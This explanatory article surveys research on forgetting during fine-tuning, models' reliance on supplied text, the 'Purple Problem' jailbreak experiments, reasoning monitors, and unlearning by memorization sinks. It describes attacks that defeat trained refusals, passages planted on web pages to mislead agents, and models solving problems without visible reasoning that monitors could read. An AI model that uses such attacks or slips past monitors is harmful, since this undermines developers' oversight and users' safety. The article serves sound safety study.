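where $H$ describes how steeply the error curves upward in each direction. One can picture the trained model at the bottom of a valley. In a narrow valley a short step sideways leads a long way up, and in a wide one it hardly matters. Ordinary training looks for a low point and ignores the width.

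Sharpness-aware minimization, a method from 2021, looks for a point whose surroundings are low as well. It chooses the parameters $\theta$ that minimize

$$\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}L(\theta+\epsilon)$$

where $L$ is the loss on the pretraining data and $\rho$ limits the size of the change $\epsilon$. This has the same form as training against adversarial examples, except that the worst-case change is to the model's parameters and not to its input.

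In one of the small-model experiments, learning to write code raised the loss on the original data by 0.5 after standard pretraining and by only 0.1 after sharpness-aware pretraining. The advantage grew with the number of pretraining tokens. It also remained when Watts and colleagues compared models with equal pretraining loss, so slower training that avoids the harmful late stage does not fully explain it.

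The method roughly doubles the computation in each training step, which would be a large burden over a whole pretraining run. The group therefore took OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and used the method only for a further 50 billion. They trained a second copy on the same data with the standard recipe. Before fine-tuning, the sharpness-aware model scored slightly lower on a set of general benchmarks, with 42.9 against 43.2. After fine-tuning on mathematics problems from MetaMath, it lost 31% less of its benchmark performance than the standard model. It lost 22% less after fine-tuning on another mathematics collection and 35% less after fine-tuning on Tülu-3, a set of instructions. When the researchers compressed both models by storing each parameter in four bits, the sharpness-aware one lost 40% less.

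This benefit did not appear after fine-tuning on MusicPile, a music dataset, and the reason is unknown. Still, the general lesson is well supported at this size. Developers who choose a pretraining recipe by the quality of the base model may choose the wrong one, because people use the model after it has been fine-tuned and compressed.

### When a model stops using what it is given

In addition to the loss of old abilities, Raghunathan's group has found a case where further training makes a model rely *more* on what it learned in pretraining and less on what the user has just told it. *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2024) found this effect in instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to do what users ask, even though one would expect such training to make a model better at using a document that the user supplies.

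They wrote test passages that contradicted well-known facts. In one, an earthquake in 2030 destroys much of Kabul and the government moves the capital to Herat. When asked for the capital of Afghanistan, a model that relies on the passage answers Herat. The researchers wrote 400 questions of this kind and altered the biographies of 500 real people. They also used an existing test in which a model must end a famous saying with the wrong word, such as "Absence makes the heart grow heavy". They ran these tests every 50 steps while fine-tuning Llama 2, Pythia and Mistral, each with about 7 billion parameters, on three common instruction datasets.

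For Llama 2, reliance on the supplied text rose from 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%. On the invented world facts, it rose from 40% to almost 90% before falling. Meanwhile, the model's average score on standard benchmarks kept improving, so a developer who watched only the benchmarks would have missed the decline. Telling the model to answer from the supplied text alone did not prevent the decline.

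In that first example, the model still relied on the text slightly more after fine-tuning than before. It had mostly lost an improvement it gained earlier in the same fine-tuning.

Goyal and colleagues tested several possible causes of the drop. They nearly eliminated it by removing the quarter of training examples that the model could answer most easily without the supplied text. To test whether the model was memorizing facts that contradicted the test passages, they removed examples that mentioned countries or capitals, but the drop persisted. It also persisted when every example came with a text, which tested whether too few had one.

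This suggests an explanation involving two kinds of training example. Some can't be answered without the supplied text, such as a request to rank players from a table of scores. Others come with a text that repeats what the model already knows, such as a question about Lionel Messi's country with a summary of his career attached. Early in fine-tuning, the model makes larger errors on the first kind, so those examples dominate the training and it learns to use the text. After that, most of the remaining improvement comes from the second kind, which the model can answer from memory, so training shifts it back towards relying on memory. The paper proves that this can happen in a very simple transformer, the type of network behind language models.

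Adding training examples with deliberately false texts helped only on similar tests. With one dataset, results improved on the altered biographies but not on the famous sayings, and accuracy on SQuAD, an ordinary reading test, fell from 76% to 62%.

Other groups have found related effects. *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-Tuning* also reports that models become worse at using supplied text, but links this to the chat template, the formatting that marks who is speaking. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues found that models rely more on supplied text after training on examples that include it. This fits the idea that the mix of examples matters.

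A 2025 Schmidt Sciences profile of Raghunathan proposes that developers regularly test whether a model follows the user's text when it conflicts with stored knowledge, and treat a steady decline as a warning that the model is becoming less adaptable. The profile does not quote her on this proposal. Such a test would take few resources, and it would have shown the decline that the benchmarks did not show.

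But a decline in reliance on supplied text isn't always bad, since the text may be false. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared three newer models of 3 to 4 billion parameters before and after instruction tuning. When a single sentence stated a falsehood, such as that Messi plays basketball, the untuned models accepted it 65–87% of the time and the tuned ones only 22–37%. The researchers regard this skepticism as the right response, but the tuned models accepted the falsehood 88–99% of the time when it came in a short, coherent passage. An attacker who plants a web page to mislead an agent can easily write such a passage.

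Training a model to rely more on the text it is given can also make it fragile. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning on examples with more supplied text, Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters became more accurate when the text was helpful but generally did worse when it was missing or wrong.

A single measure of reliance therefore can't show whether a model is getting better or worse. For example, a hospital's assistant should follow a new dosage guideline that contradicts its training but ignore a forged one. A useful warning signal would track how well the model tells these two kinds of case apart.

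### From small models to safety training

None of these experiments used a model close to today's frontier. The clearest harm from overtraining appeared in OLMo-1B, which has a billion parameters. Springer and colleagues did not find it in OLMo-7B, which was also trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models may resist the harm, or 3 trillion tokens may be too few to show it, since OLMo-1B had about 3,000 tokens per parameter and OLMo-7B only about 430. Llama-3-8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, had nearly 1,900. If the ratio is what matters, some widely used models are not far from the range where overtraining does harm, but the paper leaves this open. The evidence on context-parametric inversion comes from somewhat larger models, but they date from 2023.

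The effect is real in small models and has a plausible explanation there, but how much it matters in frontier models is unknown. Outsiders can't easily find out, because the test requires checkpoints from the middle of pretraining, which the leading companies don't publish. Frontier developers also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, and neither Springer and colleagues nor Watts and colleagues tested this kind of training.

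However, small models are a concern in their own right. Because they are cheap to run, companies train them on far more text than their size would seem to justify, and then often compress them further. The damage was greatest under these conditions.

Safety training is usually fine-tuning, so it can do the same damage. Anthropic-HH, the dataset that exposed the problem in OLMo-1B, consists partly of examples meant to make a model harmless. If safety training makes a model worse at answering science questions, developers have a reason to do less of it. The sharpness-aware results are a first step towards pretraining that avoids this conflict, although they measure retained abilities, not safe behavior.

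It is still unclear whether later fine-tuning also erodes refusals, because these papers measured what models forgot from pretraining, and a model learns most of its refusals afterwards. An overtrained model might lose refusals more easily, but its greater sensitivity to change may also help it learn them. Rofin and colleagues describe overtrained models as quicker both to learn new things and to forget old ones. Researchers could settle the question by giving checkpoints from different stages of pretraining the same safety training, fine-tuning them all on something harmless, such as mathematics, and counting how many harmful requests each one still refuses.

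## Can safety be added after a model is trained?

Most safety training is post-hoc, meaning that developers apply it as a repair after a model's main training is finished. In her April 2026 talk abstract, published by MIT EECS, Raghunathan argues that post-hoc methods fail because "standard training entangles all learned information in the same neurons". Taken literally, this would rule out nearly every current way of making a model safe. Her group's experiments support the narrower claims that an attacker can easily break trained refusals and that making a model forget one thing usually makes it lose others. Entanglement explains the difficulty of selective forgetting better than it explains the weakness of refusals.

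### One forbidden word

A chatbot may give out a dangerous recipe because its developers' definition of unsafe output didn't cover the recipe, or because they failed to enforce that definition. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Jailbreaking is Best Solved by Definition*, tested enforcement alone by choosing a rule with no gray areas, that the model must never output the word "purple". They later retitled the paper after this "Purple Problem".

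The researchers collected 3,552 questions about purple things and fine-tuned three open models of about 7 billion parameters to answer without using the word "purple". Before this training, the models avoided the word on only 11–15% of the test questions, and afterwards they avoided it on all of them. But when the researchers searched for prompts that would defeat the training, the models avoided the word less than 4% of the time. Training on those attacks brought the rate back to 100%, but a new attack adapted to the improved model cut it to below 9%. Three defenses that screened or altered the prompt did little better against adapted attacks, with success rates between 0% and 38%.

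This is the same cycle of attack and defense that certificates were meant to end for image classifiers. The rates are weak evidence about today's chatbots, because the models date from 2023 and the attacker knew everything about them, including their weights. More important, a perfect record on ordinary questions was no evidence of safety under attack, even though the rule was unambiguous.

A few lines of code that search the output for "purple" enforce the rule every time. Kim and colleagues tried the same approach on a real benchmark for toxic language, replacing every reply that an automatic toxicity scorer flagged with a refusal. The share of toxic replies fell from 32–92% to zero in five models, with no loss on a reading test. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the benchmark used the same scorer to decide what was toxic. The researchers argued that developers can do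 well on such benchmarks by enforcing a definition, whether or not it is any good. Another benchmark's classifier was a poor definition because, when used as a filter, it rejected 64% of one model's answers to harmless reading questions.

The Purple Problem shows that, for an exact rule, checking a model's output is far more dependable than training the model to obey. Developers add output filters after training too, so the result doesn't show that safety has to come earlier. Few real rules are exact, though, and a filter for a vaguer one is usually a trained model that can itself be fooled.

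Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the outputs and the written reasoning may miss more. Lindsey's team wants developers to deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity while it runs, which would be another addition to a finished model. Agents that browse the web have further weak points. Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, found that components meant to improve an agent's ordinary performance can make it easier to attack.

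### Why forgetting is hard

A filter hides information stored in a model but doesn't remove it. Removal matters when a publisher withdraws an article, when a person asks a company to delete private data, or when anyone can download the model and run it without the filter. Raghunathan's claim about entangled neurons comes from work on unlearning, which means removing the influence of chosen training data from a model.

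Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, trained a model on 20,000 short children's stories once each and on another 100 stories 128 times each, so that it memorized the repeated ones. For comparison, they trained a second model on repeated stories with random strings of tokens attached. They then used two existing methods to find the neurons responsible for the memorized text and switch them off. The better method removed the random strings with little harm to the model's general language ability. Ordinary stories were harder to remove, and removing them did more damage.

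The likely reason is that a model can reproduce an ordinary memorized story largely from its general knowledge of stories. It doesn't have to store the whole story separately, so there is no separate copy to delete. The paper proves a version of this for a simple linear network. Training does not lead the network to store a memorized item apart from its general knowledge, even when it could.

The abstract's phrase "all learned information" therefore overstates the paper's findings, since the random strings were fairly easy to remove. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) also separated memorized text from general ability in finished models. They sorted the components of a model's weights by how sharply the error curves around them, and removed those linked to memorization. The edited language models could still reason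 logically and answer questions from a supplied text, but got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts. Some separation is possible after training, but many developers would not want to accept this drop in ability.

### Can a neuron with one job be entangled?

Two publications from late 2026 seem to contradict Raghunathan more directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers were wrong to think of neurons as arbitrary mixtures of unrelated concepts. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A neuron has two poles because its positive and negative activity can do different things. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and the figure depends on what counts as one job.

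Anthropic published the other, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron contributes to a model's output, as well as what activates it. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

One of their examples suggests that the conflict is mostly about words. A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes the name "John" both when the topic is John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. One could reasonably say that this neuron has a single function, promoting "John", but it serves two facts that the model presumably learned from very different texts. Switching it off to remove knowledge of the hacking tool might also damage the model's recall of facts about the Bible.

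Cammarata asks what a neuron does, while unlearning depends on which training data shaped the neuron and which other knowledge relies on it. A neuron can have one clear function even if thousands of sources shaped it. If Raghunathan meant that neurons combine unrelated concepts at random, the new findings would be evidence against her claim. The wording of her abstract allows that reading, but the results of the experiments with children's stories don't depend on it.

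Clearer neurons might still make post-hoc repairs easier, because an engineer who can read what each neuron contributes has a better idea of what to edit. The number of neurons involved makes this difficult. Shone and Dunlap found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represent related concepts. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, argues that neurons are sparse, meaning that only a few matter at any moment. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that the sparsity figures come from one model, and reports tests of 23. For each token, larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

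Other critics doubt the broader optimism. Chris Potts of Stanford said the essay was little more than a hunch, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

The evidence on existing unlearning methods favors Raghunathan, regardless of who is right about neurons. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined open models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

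### Giving each source its own neurons

If training mixes everything together, developers could try to separate what the model may later have to forget from the start. Ghosal and colleagues tried the obvious way of doing this with the repeated stories, and it failed. They reserved some neurons for the stories and let the stories change only those neurons. The model became worse at language in general because most of its neurons learned nothing from the stories. Deleting the reserved neurons did further damage, since the other neurons had learned to work with them present.

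Their own design, memorization sinks, is less strict. Every text trains a set of shared neurons and also switches on a few neurons from a separate pool, called sinks. The choice of sinks depends only on the text's identity, so the same text always switches on the same ones. A memorized passage ends up in its sinks without being forced there, because training on other texts keeps overwriting it in the shared neurons.

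An invented example shows how. Suppose a fact appears in only one text, and the model knows it fully when the shared neurons' part, $a$, and the sinks' part, $b$, add up to 1. Each time the text comes up, training closes half the remaining gap, split equally between the two. In between, other texts overwrite half of what the shared neurons hold but leave these sinks alone. If $g=1-\tfrac{a}{2}-b$ is the gap when the text returns, then

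$$a\leftarrow \frac{a}{2}+\frac{g}{4},\qquad b\leftarrow b+\frac{g}{4}$$

Both parts start at 0 and reach 0.25 after the text's first appearance. The shared part peaks at 0.28 after the second and then shrinks. By the tenth, the sinks hold 0.88 and the shared neurons only 0.07. As the sinks fill up, the model makes smaller errors on the text, so the shared neurons stop relearning what they lose. A rule of grammar stays in the shared neurons because nearly every text reinforces it there.

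Real sinks also lose some of what they memorize, since other texts use them too, but the researchers saw a similar pattern. In a small model, the shared neurons seemed to memorize some of the repeated stories early in training and lose part of this later. Standard models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters predicted the repeated stories far better than new ones. Removing the sinks closed at least half of that gap, but the separation was incomplete.

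### Six million removable articles

In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) applied the idea to whole sources. A source can be an article, a publisher or a group of texts on one topic. Its name seeds a random number generator that picks its sinks, so the same name always gives the same sinks. To make the model forget a source, the developer stops using that source's sinks, which takes no further training.

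The main experiment used a model with a billion parameters, trained on Wikipedia with each of its roughly 6 million articles as a separate source. Each layer that contained sinks had 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 sinks, of which every article used 100. Any one of an article's sinks has a 100 in 8,000 chance of also belonging to some other given article, so two articles share on average

$$100\times\frac{100}{8000}=1.25$$

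sinks in each layer. The overlap between any two articles is therefore tiny, but no sink belongs to one article alone. Each serves about 75,000 of them. What belongs to an article is its particular combination.

To test forgetting, the researchers turned facts from the articles into fill-in-the-blank questions and compared the probability the model gave the right answer with the probabilities it gave several plausible wrong ones. They asked the questions once with the article's own sinks and once with those of the most similar other article. With the other article's sinks, the model could still recall facts that had appeared in several articles but mostly lost those from only one. It could work out the remaining single-article facts from other knowledge.

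The standard for unlearning is a model retrained from scratch without the source, which is normally far too expensive. The researchers trained one for comparison, and the model with the article's sinks turned off closely matched it on average. Two post-hoc methods did much worse, destroying facts from related articles at about the same rate as they removed the target article's facts.

A second experiment tested whether the forgetting would last. The researchers trained a model on web text and the seven Harry Potter books. They treated the books as one source and divided the web text into 5,000 topics. With the Harry Potter sinks off, the model continued the opening sentence of the first book with a report of a city council meeting. They then fine-tuned it on part of the books and measured how well it predicted the rest. It relearned them at about the same pace as a model that had never read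 them. When they instead used a post-hoc method to make a standard model forget the books, fewer than ten steps of fine-tuning undid the forgetting.

This is good evidence for the central idea, at least in a small model. The new design also caused little loss of general ability. The model built with it averaged 56.0% on four standard benchmarks, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model of the same size, a difference within the margin of error.

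### What would still be hard to remove

Ghosal and colleagues did not test models much larger than a billion parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards. They also left open whether the separation survives the later training that turns a base model into a useful assistant. Given the damage that fine-tuning can do, the separation may not survive.

Developers also have to label the sources before pretraining begins. If they label by publisher, they can remove a newspaper but not a single article, and they can't remove only the text about one person, which would be spread across publishers. A developer who already knew that a source was dangerous could leave it out of the training data. The advantage of sinks is that developers can decide what to remove after training, for example once a court rules on a copyright claim.

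When someone uses the model, the system switches on the sinks for the single source that most resembles the prompt. If a question draws on two articles, the model can therefore use the specific knowledge from at most one of them. The paper leaves such questions to future work.

Switching off is also not the same as deleting. In the experiments, the forgotten facts were still in the model's weights, and the system just didn't use the sinks that held them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the article's title could presumably switch them back on. Developers can delete a source for good by setting its sinks to zero, but other sources use those sinks too. One deletion costs every other Wikipedia article about 1.25 of its 100 sinks in each layer. If the choices are random, 80 deletions would wipe out about 63% of the pool:

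$$1-\left(1-\frac{100}{8000}\right)^{80}\approx0.63$$

Permanent deletion would therefore suit a few large sources much better than millions of small ones.

For safety, the hardest case is a dangerous skill that a model has learned from many sources. Finding security holes in software is one example, because manuals, textbooks, forum posts and ordinary code all teach parts of it. In this design, whatever many sources reinforce ends up in the shared neurons, which don't change when a developer removes a source. Related Wikipedia facts survived for this reason, and a widely taught skill would too.

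Developers could instead label everything about hacking as one source, as the researchers did with Harry Potter. But hacking depends on a general understanding of programs that no developer would want to remove, whereas facts about Hogwarts have little use elsewhere. Ghosal and colleagues did not test dangerous skills, so nobody knows how much hacking ability would remain. Even perfect removal would only make the model equivalent to one that had never read the labeled texts. The retrained Wikipedia model could still answer some questions about articles it had never seen, and a more capable model could probably work out more.
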